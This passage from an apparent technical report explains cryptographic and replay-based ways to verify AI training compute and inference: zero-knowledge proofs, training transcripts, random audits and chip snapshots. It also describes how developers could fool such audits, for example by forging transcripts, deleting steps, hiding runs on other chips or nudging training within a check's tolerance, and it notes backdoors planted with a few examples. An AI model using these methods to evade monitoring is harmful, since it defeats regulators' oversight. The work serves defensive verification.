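A zero-knowledge proof avoids it by hiding the signature as well. The check works as follows.

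1. When the authority issues the document, it includes a public key that belongs to the phone. The matching private key stays in a secure chip, so nobody can use a copy of the document on another phone.
2. The website sends the phone a new random number, and the secure chip signs it.
3. The phone proves that it knows a document with a valid signature from the authority, that the document has not expired and has the "over 18" item set to yes, and that the key named in it signed the website's number.
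4. The website checks the proof using the authority's public key.

The website learns that an adult's phone produced the proof, and usually which authority issued the document. It doesn't receive a signature that it could compare with one sent to another website. If the document contains only a date of birth, the phone can instead use a range proof to show that the date is at least 18 years ago.

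Cryptographers have known how to do this in principle since the 1980s, when David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials, the general form of the idea. The most practical schemes were hard to deploy because they used special kinds of signature. According to Biometric Update's *Google researchers build zero knowledge proof scheme with mdocs*, a scheme such as BBS+ would have required changes to the secure chip and operating system of every device, as well as to the systems of the authorities that issue documents.

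*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) takes the opposite approach and builds a proof around the signatures that authorities already use. These are made with ECDSA, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. D'Intino, a software developer who worked through the paper with colleagues, describes issuing a document as "a regular ECDSA issuance". The zero-knowledge proof is used only when the holder shows the document to a website.

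Proving that an ECDSA signature is valid used to be slow because the arithmetic of the standard curve doesn't suit the shortcuts many proof systems use. Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, combined the sum-check method with Ligero, a hash-based proof system that needs no secret setup, and designed circuits for ECDSA. eid-privacy's *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA (Frigo & shelat 2024)*, a summary of their paper, gives proof times of 60 milliseconds for one signature and 1.2 seconds on a phone for a complete standard identity document.

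*ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) also reduces the phone's work by giving up short proofs. A SNARK for a blockchain has to be small because thousands of computers may store and check it. An age proof goes to one website with plenty of capacity, while the phone that produces it has little to spare. The slides set a limit of one megabyte for code and data and less than half a gigabyte of working memory. A regulator receiving a few compute proofs a year could likewise accept large ones if that made the developer's work easier.

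The eid-privacy summary describes the system as safe against quantum computers, but this applies only to the proof. Someone who could break elliptic-curve cryptography could forge the authority's signature on a false document and then correctly prove that the signature was valid.

### Google Wallet, the EU app and their critics

Google announced in 2025 that it was adding private age checks based on this work to Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and documents. In *Highlights of libZK, the Google Wallet ZKP*, Mohnblatt welcomed it as a rare high-performance system of this kind from outside the blockchain industry.

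The European Commission published the first version of an age-verification app in July 2025 for member states to adapt. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain piloted it first. The app is a forerunner of the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which will let people show websites selected facts about themselves. The app's basic design makes it harder for websites to link a person's visits, without using zero-knowledge proofs. The phone receives a batch of signed "over 18" statements and uses each only once, so two websites never see the same signature. But the issuer has seen every signature and could work with a website to identify the visitor. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this too, and the technical specification includes one based on Frigo and shelat's method as an option.

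Good cryptography does not guarantee a usable product. Neuhaus (2026), in *Anonymous age verification*, recalls working on an earlier EU research project that tried to build one from privacy-preserving credentials. He says the attempt failed partly because the code ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, which made it very hard to audit.

Critics of age checks worry most about websites that don't use the private method. A zero-knowledge option is little help to someone using a website that requires a photograph of her passport. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a cryptography blog's introduction to the subject, warns that routine checks could produce a "transcript of everything you do online". Some laws allow websites to delete identity data after a check but don't require them to, and websites that sell advertising have a strong reason to keep it.

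The private method also leaves some people out, because making the proof requires both a recognised document and a phone with the right secure chip. If the alternative is a face scan or an uploaded document, the people left out give up more privacy than those who can make the proof.

Age proofs also depend on the issuer. If an authority records the wrong date of birth, the holder can produce a valid proof of the wrong age. The issuer's name can also reveal the visitor's probable nationality if a small country signed the document. The authority also needs a way to cancel the document on a stolen phone. A list of cancelled serial numbers would do this, but it would make visits linkable again if phones had to reveal their numbers. At a meeting recorded in W3C CCG's *CCG Weekly 2025-04-29* (2025), shelat and a colleague from Google presented extensions for cancelling documents and hiding the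 issuer. These extensions address privacy, but websites would still have to trust the authorities.

The proof also does not show who is using the phone. The secure chip proves only that someone controls a key, as a signature on the blockchain does. A teenager could therefore pass an age check by borrowing an adult's unlocked phone, much as an exchange could borrow coins for a snapshot of its reserves.

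### What a compute total lacks

For an age check, the authority usually took the date of birth from official records and signed the document long before any website asked about age, so the holder had little chance to change the date to pass the check. No comparable body currently signs a statement of how much computing went into a model. A cloud company could sign for the chips it rented out, and a chip could in principle sign its own operation count. A developer using its own data centre could also sign, but it would then be vouching for its own compliance.

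Reserve proofs are closer than age checks to what a compute limit needs. A developer wants its total training compute to look small, just as an exchange wants the debts it owes customers to look small, and either can cheat by leaving something out. But an exchange's customers know their own balances and lose money if the exchange ignores them, whereas no customer will notice if a developer leaves 30,000 training steps out of its log.

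Companies that rent chips to the developer could play part of this role. Suppose a developer trains a model on chips from three cloud companies and commits to a tree of chip-hours. Each company could check that its own hours appear in the tree, much as a customer checks her balance. If all three checked, the developer would find it hard to hide an omission. But they would have less incentive to do so than an exchange's customers, because a cloud company has already been paid and may not want to report a valuable client. The check would also miss any computing the developer did on its own chips or on those of a fourth company it never named.

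AI compute has no equivalent of the blockchain, which gives an exchange's customers a public record of the coins at every address, kept by people the exchange doesn't control. But that record supports only the exchange's claims about its reserves. The exchange itself supplies all the figures for its debts, which are the half of the proof that resembles a compute total.

An exchange that is short of coins can borrow enough to pass a one-day check, but a developer gains nothing from preparing for a particular day because it can't undo the operations it has already performed. A regulator would still learn very little from a one-day check about the developer's total compute, which builds up over months. The developer would have to commit to its records throughout the run, with no gaps between periods. The exchanges' proofs offer little experience of this because each covers a single moment.

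## What does it cost to prove a neural network's computation in zero knowledge?

Compute limits apply to training, but most work on proving neural networks has dealt with inference (running a finished model). Producing a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. The ratio of the two, called proving overhead, is the usual measure. For large language models, it fell from more than 1,000 in 2024 to below 100 in 2026. Proofs of training still work only for much smaller models or for limited kinds of fine-tuning.

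### Matrix products, curves and rounding

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 4,096^3, or about 69 billion, multiplications. A proof with a separate equation for each multiplication would be far too slow, but a proof can avoid this because checking a matrix product takes much less work than calculating it.

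Suppose the prover multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks random weights, say 1 and 10 for the rows and 1 and 20 for the columns. The weighted sum of the first matrix's rows is (31, 42), and the weighted sum of the second's columns is (125, 167). If the product is right, 31 × 125 + 42 × 167 must equal 19 + 20 × 22 + 10 × 43 + 200 × 50. Both sides equal 10,889, and a wrong entry in the product would almost certainly make them differ.

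For the larger matrices, the sum to check has only 4,096 terms, and sum-check can prove it without revealing the matrices. The prover must still add up the rows and columns, but that takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) used a version of this check for the matrix products in a language model.

Between the matrix products, the network applies nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. These functions are a small part of the original calculation but account for much of the work of proving it, because additions and multiplications can't express them directly. Older systems broke each number into bits, as a range proof does. Newer ones use a public table of every allowed input and its output, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

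Suppose the table has the entries 1, 4 and 9, each an input and output packed into one number, and the prover used 4, 4 and 9. Then 1/(X+4) + 1/(X+4) + 1/(X+9) equals 2/(X+4) + 1/(X+9) for every X. If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(X+5), which no combination of table entries can match, so the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random X.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counted 108 billion of these lookups in a proof for 4,096 tokens and a language model with 32 billion parameters. So many lookups also create a security problem, because a false entry can cancel out if it is repeated enough times. If the arithmetic is modulo 101, for example, a false entry used 101 times adds 101/(X+5), which is zero, so the check misses it. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2 billion, so Solberg splits the lookups into batches smaller than that prime.

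Softmax is even harder to prove. Language models use it in attention to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token. It takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting shares add up to 1. Each share depends on every score, so a lookup table would need an entry for every possible list of scores.

Sun and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the same constant from every score, which leaves the shares unchanged. With the right constant, the exponentials add up to 1, so each share is just the exponential of its own shifted score. The prover needs to show only that the shares add up to 1, not how it found the constant. Because e^(a+b) equals e^a × e^b, the prover can also split each score into parts and look up the exponential of each part separately. For a six-digit score, this takes three tables of 100 entries instead of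 one table of a million.

Rounding is the remaining difficulty. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, while proof systems use whole numbers modulo a prime. The prover therefore multiplies every value by a scale factor, such as 1,000, and rounds the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which softmax should produce shares of 1/3 and 2/3, but a careless division with a scale factor of 1,000 produces 1/4 and 1/2.

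Floating-point results also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the software or the number of requests the chip handles at once. A tiny difference can change one token the model chooses and then everything it writes afterwards. Solberg therefore defined an exact whole-number version of the model and proved that version's computation instead. The whole-number version chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection.

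### From one hour to nine seconds

Early systems translated whole networks into general-purpose circuits. ZKML, from 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of a language model with 81 million parameters.

zkLLM, from the same year, was the first system built for large language models. Its largest test used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens. The proof took 803 seconds on one A100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, after a one-time commitment to the weights that took 986 seconds. It was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and a verifier could check it in a few seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a later test of zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter version, which took 388 seconds.

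The original calculation for the 13-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 13 billion × 2,048 operations, or 5 × 10^13. An A100 can do that in roughly half a second, so zkLLM takes around 1,500 times as long to prove the calculation as the A100 takes to run it.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, set out to prove a complete reply. They argued that zkLLM had concentrated on components such as softmax and that other work had proved only a single token. A model writes one token at a time, but once the reply exists, the prover can work on the whole text together and show that the model would have written it. DeepProve proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

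Such rates depend heavily on the length of the text. In tests for *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve's software took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 on 32 processor threads, or about 9 tokens a minute. Going from 4 tokens to 32 raised the proving time by a factor of about 1.8, so most of the time for a very short text is fixed overhead. Some published times are also estimates, such as the GPU times for GPT-2 in *NanoZK* (2026), which are projected from measurements of smaller components on CPUs.

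Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces zkSNARKs showing that a reply came from a model the provider had committed to. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, but the prover's work depends mainly on the roughly 17 billion used for each token.

FlashProve processed about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a newer Nvidia chip, with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. To reach this speed, the prover has to handle 24 requests together, which takes about 223 seconds, or an average of about nine seconds per request. With one request at a time, the rate was 17 tokens a second, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype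 for MoE models*, gives a proof size of 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens. Checking the proof took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast, although differences in hardware may explain part of this. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as widely used software running the same model on eight H100s, or 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

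### What one FlashProve proof covers

The 110 tokens a second include those in the user's prompt. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but certifies only the model's top choice for the next token. A batch of 24 proofs therefore takes nearly four minutes to certify 24 tokens. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but it applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top choice.

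FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which many services use to vary their replies. It also can't detect when a provider cuts a reply short, because the shortened version passes as complete.

The proof applies to a whole-number version of Maverick, built from a compressed release that stores the weights in 4 bits each. On two sets of text, its top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the mismatches were independent, then even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply from the 16-bit model would match the whole-number version throughout only about once in 1,100 tries. A provider that wants to prove every token strictly would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to customers.

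Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that failed proofs also create a privacy problem. If a provider serves the floating-point model and sometimes can't produce a proof, the failures depend on calculations it is trying to hide, so someone who sends enough requests could learn about the model from the pattern of failures. Song proposes keeping the floating-point model and checking a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding errors.

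The FlashProve team also tried to prevent the soundness bugs that are common in other proof systems. They proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean too. The faster verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and nobody has formally checked the prover.

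Most of the proving time seems to go into showing that the calculation is correct rather than hiding the weights. Sable, which is not zero-knowledge, took 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Solberg. FlashProve, which does hide the weights, took 0.56, counting only the parameters Maverick uses for each token. zkLLM took 30.2. The systems ran on different chips and proved different statements, so small differences between these figures mean little.

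Proofs without zero knowledge can reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short, so a regulator should check what a vendor means by the term.

An inference proof doesn't reveal how much computing went into training the model. It could still help a regulator check which model a data centre is running, or confirm that its chips are serving customers. Anthropic presents FlashProve as one possible tool among several for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

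### Hidden weights, public architecture

These systems can hide the weights, but the verifier usually knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the sizes of the matrices and how they connect. The architecture determines which equations the verifier has to check. Sun and colleagues assumed that developers would describe the architecture in their technical reports anyway. Meta had published Maverick's architecture before Anthropic tested FlashProve.

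This is a serious drawback for a compute limit, because anyone who knows the matrix sizes can calculate the number of parameters, which the developer of the 600-billion-parameter model wanted to keep secret.

To hide the architecture, a prover could fit its model into a public template large enough for many different models. The proof's size, its arrival time and any failures would then have to be independent of the model inside. Song aims to hide the number of layers, their width and whether the model uses experts, but the current version still reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models. Song leaves hiding the differences between types of architecture to later work. A large template would also make a small model take more work to prove, because the prover would have to do the template's extra computation or convincingly imitate it.

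### Why training is harder

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of data. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Finally, an optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that each step adds all three parts to the proof, so proving time grows with the length of the run.

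Training takes only about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same tokens, but it changes the weights at every step. A training proof therefore needs a new commitment to the weights after each step and has to show that the next step starts from them. Otherwise a developer could prove a series of correct but unrelated steps. For inference, a provider can commit to a finished model once and use that commitment for millions of replies. FlashProve's commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

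Training also needs finer rounding. Suppose the scale factor is 1,000 and a parameter should change by 0.0004. The change becomes 0.4 in scaled units and rounds to zero, so the parameter never moves, even if the same update is repeated many times. A larger scale factor fixes this but requires larger lookup tables. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the effect for one training step on a single image with MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. Raising the scale factor from 4,096 to 32,768 increased the proving time from 47.5 to 328 seconds.

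The first practical protocols avoided most of these difficulties by working with very simple models. Garg and co-authors showed in 2023 how to prove that a committed model came from running a stated learning algorithm on committed data, but their system handled logistic regression, which has no layers. zkDL, also from 2023, could prove one batch update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second.

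Kaizen, from 2024, used recursion to combine the training steps into one proof that doesn't get larger as the number of steps grows. Proving each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, took about 15 minutes. This is much slower than zkDL, partly because VGG-11 uses each weight at many positions in an image and partly because Kaizen also had to link the steps. A related proof, showing that a developer had trained a model with a formal privacy guarantee, took around 100 hours even for a standard set of small images.

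Work on large language models has mostly dealt with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million entries, but LoRA can represent a change to it with two thin matrices that have about 82,000 entries in total. The prover commits to the frozen weights once and has far fewer changing numbers to track.

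*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters, while hiding the original weights, the additions made to them in fine-tuning and the training data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take nearly two days. Checking is much faster because recursion combines the proofs of individual steps into one. The final proof for the whole run was 4.1 megabytes and took 181 milliseconds to check.

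Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model performs, rather than proving its training steps. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the developer proves the model's performance on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof could support a claim about what a model can do, but not about training compute, because two models can perform equally well after very different amounts of training.

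### Proving the training first and asking questions later

ZkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, shows what a regulator could do with a full proof of training. It has two stages.

1. The developer commits to each training example and to an order for using them, drawn from a public source of random numbers. It then proves the training batch by batch and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
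2. An auditor later sends a question in the form of a program that takes the data and weights as inputs. The developer runs the program and returns the answer, with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in the first stage.

An auditor might ask whether the training data include a copyrighted work, or whether a social network's recommendation system is hiding certain posts. The auditor can choose the question after training starts, but the answer applies only to the run that the developer committed to.

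The random order prevents the developer from influencing the model by arranging the training examples, but it doesn't help if someone has tampered with the examples themselves. It cost as little as $10 in rented computing to prove the training of a simple recommendation system, and as little as $108 for an image classifier.

ZkAudit makes the model's architecture public and requires the developer to post a separate commitment for every training example, so anyone can count the examples. For a language model trained on texts of equal length, a competitor could work out the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and would then need only the number of passes through the data to calculate the total compute.

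The table gives one result for each system. The times show roughly how long proving takes, but they can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different hardware and cover different claims.

| System | What it proved | Proving time and proof size | What stayed public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | One run of an 81-million-parameter language model | About 1 hour | Architecture |
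| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B on 2,048 tokens, one A100 | 803 seconds; under 200 kB | Architecture |
| DeepProve (2026) | Complete replies from GPT-2 | About 174 tokens a minute | Architecture |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick on 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, one H100 | About 223 seconds; 18.78 MB per request | Architecture |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds; 135 MiB | Architecture; weights leak over many proofs |
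| zkDL (2023) | One batch update of a 10-million-parameter network | Under 1 second | Architecture |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | Architecture |
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step of MobileNet v2 on a single image | 47.5 to 328 seconds | Architecture and number of training examples |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA step for a 13-billion-parameter model | About 250 seconds | Architecture |

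## How can a training run be recorded so that it can be checked later?

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are slow because the prover has to prove every step. A developer can instead keep a detailed record of the run and let a checker repeat a few randomly chosen parts. If the results match the record, most of the record is probably accurate. Repeating a step takes roughly as much computation as the original step did, but the checker normally has to see the data and the weights.

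### What the record contains

A record of a training run, called a training transcript, must contain everything a checker needs to repeat the run. This includes the code and settings, the random seeds, the training data in the order they were used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. A checkpoint should also include the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, because they affect the next update.

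Suppose the developer of the 600-billion-parameter model trains it for a million steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. To check the 1,000 steps after step 412,000, the checker loads the checkpoint saved at that step, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer must commit to the whole transcript before the checker chooses which steps to repeat. Otherwise, the developer could repair those parts of the transcript before the check.

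For a compute limit, the transcript helps show that the developer's parameter and token counts are true. But it covers only the path from the starting weights to the finished model, so abandoned runs and synthetic data generation would need separate records.

Transcripts also take a lot of storage. At 12 bytes per parameter, which is typical when the optimiser's averages are included, each checkpoint of this model takes 7.2 terabytes, and a thousand take 7.2 petabytes.

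### Replaying the largest changes

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a training transcript designed to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief may have the finished weights but not the training history. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, lists the examples in each batch and hashes them, then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

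The verifier measures how much the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints and replays the intervals with the largest changes from each pass through the data. It chooses these because honest training usually changes the weights gradually, while a forger trying to save work has to make a large jump at some point. The verifier accepts an interval if the replayed weights are within a set distance of the recorded ones. It also tests whether the starting weights look random, or asks for a separate proof if training began from an existing model.

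Later analysis found that forgers could exploit the scheme's tolerance for numerical error.

The scheme also assumes that a forger wants to do less work than honest training would take. But Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that a developer that has broken a compute limit might willingly spend twice as much to hide the forbidden run. The developer also knows the true training history, which could help it invent a similar one. For example, it could present one long run as several short ones by claiming that the final weights of each were the random starting weights of the next. Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate every run's starting weights from a short seed with a known random number generator.

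### Testing what the model remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out to stop forgers who are willing to spend more than the original run cost. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Data, requires the developer to commit to its random seed and data order in advance. Otherwise the developer could choose starting weights close to the finished model, or design training examples that push the weights in a direction it wants.

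A commitment to the data order works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the training data comes from the model's own attempts. As Shavit points out, the developer can't commit to data that don't exist yet.

Choi and colleagues also found a way to test every interval without replaying it. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen, and the effect fades as training goes on. The checker can therefore compare the model's improvement on the examples listed for an interval with its improvement on examples held back from training.

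Take the improvement score that 10% of the held-back examples fall below. About 10% of the examples that the developer listed but secretly skipped should also fall below it, because the model trained on neither group. If 4% of all the listed examples fall below that score, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them, since skipping more would put more than 4% there.

The tests added as little as 1.3% to the original run's compute. Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics without a proof of security, and expect them to miss changes to a few examples. For a compute limit, the main worry is data that the developer used but didn't list. The checker can't test a model's memory of examples it has never seen, so it still has to replay some intervals of the run.

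### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the record is false. One check at a random place misses the false part with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. To find it with 99% probability, the checker must make this at most 0.01, which requires

k ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the record is false, 459 random checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one false part, however long the record is. The same chance takes about 4.6 million checks if only one part in a million is false.

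A checker is slightly more likely to find a false step if it never picks the same step twice. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a run of 200 steps, 10 of which are false. Checking 10 different steps has a 40.85% chance of finding at least one false step, compared with 40.13% if the same step can be picked more than once. But if only one step in a run of a million is false, the checker has to replay 990,000 steps to have a 99% chance of finding it.

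One false training step hardly affects a compute total, but it matters much more for a rule about training data. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger.

However, a small false part of a record can hide a lot of computing. Suppose our developer deletes 30,000 consecutive steps from its transcript and renumbers the rest. Every remaining checkpoint is genuine, and only one of the 970 intervals left is false, the one spanning the deletion. A checker that chose intervals at random would have to replay nearly all of them to be confident of finding the false one.

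Replaying the largest changes would probably work better here, because the weights would move as far across the gap as they normally do in 31,000 steps. The developer could spread the jump over many invented checkpoints, but then much more of the record would be false and random checks would be more likely to find it. A regulator would therefore want to use both methods.

Each check also repeats a whole interval. If 10 of 1,000 intervals are false, the checker has to replay about 370 for a 99% chance of finding a false one, which takes more than a third of the computing in the original run. With a checkpoint after every step, 459 checks would take less than 0.05% of that computing, but the checkpoints would fill 7.2 exabytes.

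### Snapshots from the chips

A developer could submit an accurate transcript of a small training run without disclosing a larger one. To address this, Shavit's scheme has the chip's built-in software pause the work at random moments and hash the part of the model in the chip's memory. An inspector later collects the hashes, and the developer has to supply a transcript that accounts for each of them.

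The same kind of calculation gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and exceeds a limit by 1.27 × 10^26 operations. At the speed Shavit assumes, the excess would occupy about 4,030 chips for a year, or 4% of the developer's chips. If each of these chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it has saved at least one in the past month is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of containing evidence, and 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of finding some.

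Detecting smaller violations takes many more inspections. With the same number of chips, it would take 24,300 inspections a year to find a run that exceeds the limit by about 3 × 10^23 operations, the amount of computing used to train GPT-3. Snapshots from before the run crossed the limit don't count as evidence, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs that reach about twice the limit.

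The scheme also needs a reliable way to tell a real transcript from a forged one, which Shavit left as an open problem. Inspectors would have one advantage because the developer must commit to its transcript before knowing which tests they will use. They could keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Getting the same answer twice

Even an honest run may give different results when repeated, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

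A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits long sums among many small processors. In some operations it adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Spreading a model over more chips also changes the order, which affects the result more with the short number formats that make training cheaper. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predictions on two chips and on four. It found that 18 times as many predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

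Software can fix the order of operations so that the same equipment always produces the same bits, but this slows training down. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, while Xia and colleagues measured 13% to 77%, with the largest slowdown for a small model and long texts. *DASH* (2026) reports that fixing the order in attention can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. It also describes a schedule that makes the backward pass of this repeatable version up to 1.28 times as fast.

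Repeatable training is already possible for the largest models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

Getting the same bits from different kinds of chip is harder. Chips may round at different points, treat very small numbers as zero or generate different random numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues removed these differences for Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. They published its data, code and checkpoints, so volunteers can repeat single training steps on ordinary computers, including Apple laptops, and compare every bit. But standard software would have trained the same model 5.2 times as fast on the six servers they used.

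Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead for 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit sum can often hold the exact result, which doesn't depend on the order of addition. Their software checks whether rounding could have affected a result and, if so, recalculates it exactly. For operations that would rarely pass this check, it uses exact arithmetic from the start. For models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this made each step with larger inputs take 11.8% to 60.5% longer. In a test of 200 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips.

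### Allowing for rounding or demanding an exact match

A checker can avoid these costs by tolerating small differences, provided that no one can hide cheating among them. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest runs differ on ten kinds of GPU. They compared gradients instead of weights and looked at the whole distribution of differences, because a single average can hide a large change in a few places. When checking a run, they triple the measured limits to avoid rejecting honest work.

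Su and colleagues then tested an attacker who nudges training, as strongly as the check allows, to change a model's answers to 100 chosen inputs. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the attacker changed all 100 answers of a 4-billion-parameter language model under a check based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, but none under the gradient check. Under a memory test modelled on Proof-of-Training-Data and applied to ten-step segments, the attacker changed 86. The experiment used only the central test from each older scheme, so these results don't measure how well the complete schemes work.

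In one estimate for a million training steps, five checkers replay a random 5% of the intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computing. Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 tebibytes to about 46 gibibytes. These figures are for fine-tuning a single matrix with 25 million entries, so they are a poor guide to the computing and storage needed to check a large pre-training run.

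Xia and colleagues require an exact match instead. In their system, ReplayAudit, a company fine-tunes a model for a customer and commits to a record of each step. The auditor checks steps chosen at random and adds checks where the reported error or the size of the update looks unusual. In one test, a company reported an update of zero when the true size was about 0.085. The auditor found this on its eighth check, after replaying 34 steps. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

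The extra checks help only if cheating makes a step look unusual. When Xia and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, at a few steps, the extra checks shortened the audit by 49% in one case and 67% in another. When they skipped updates instead, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. They also chose the number of checks knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor couldn't do.

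Both systems protect a customer against a company that skips work or tampers with it. Neither can rule out unrecorded training on other chips, which is a bigger concern when enforcing a compute limit.

### Keeping the model hidden during a check

Replaying a training run normally gives the verifier everything it needs to copy the developer's work. Choi and colleagues assume the verifier will keep the data and weights safe. Su and colleagues don't protect the data during an audit, and ReplayAudit lets the verifier see both the data and the model.

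Random checks limit how much data the verifier sees. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer can hold back each batch until the verifier asks for it. A verifier that replays 5% of the training steps sees 5% of the examples if training makes one pass through the data, and about 40% if it makes ten passes in different orders. Random checks don't protect the weights in the same way, because a single checkpoint from late in the run is almost the finished model.

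To keep both secret, the two sides have to put the replay inside a zero-knowledge proof, a sealed room or a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that uses a TEE. A large model doesn't fit into a TEE, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The company doing the training stores and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks. A TEE can later replay one block and show the customer whether the result matches the record, without revealing the weights.

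Recording the blocks increased training time by 11% to 36% for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the larger model, the records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for only 2,048 training examples. The TEE needed about two minutes to check one of the largest blocks, almost as long as all the training on those examples.

Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would give an 87.3% chance of detecting a company that skips a quarter of the steps. If the company instead changes a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks would give only a 50% chance of detecting the change.

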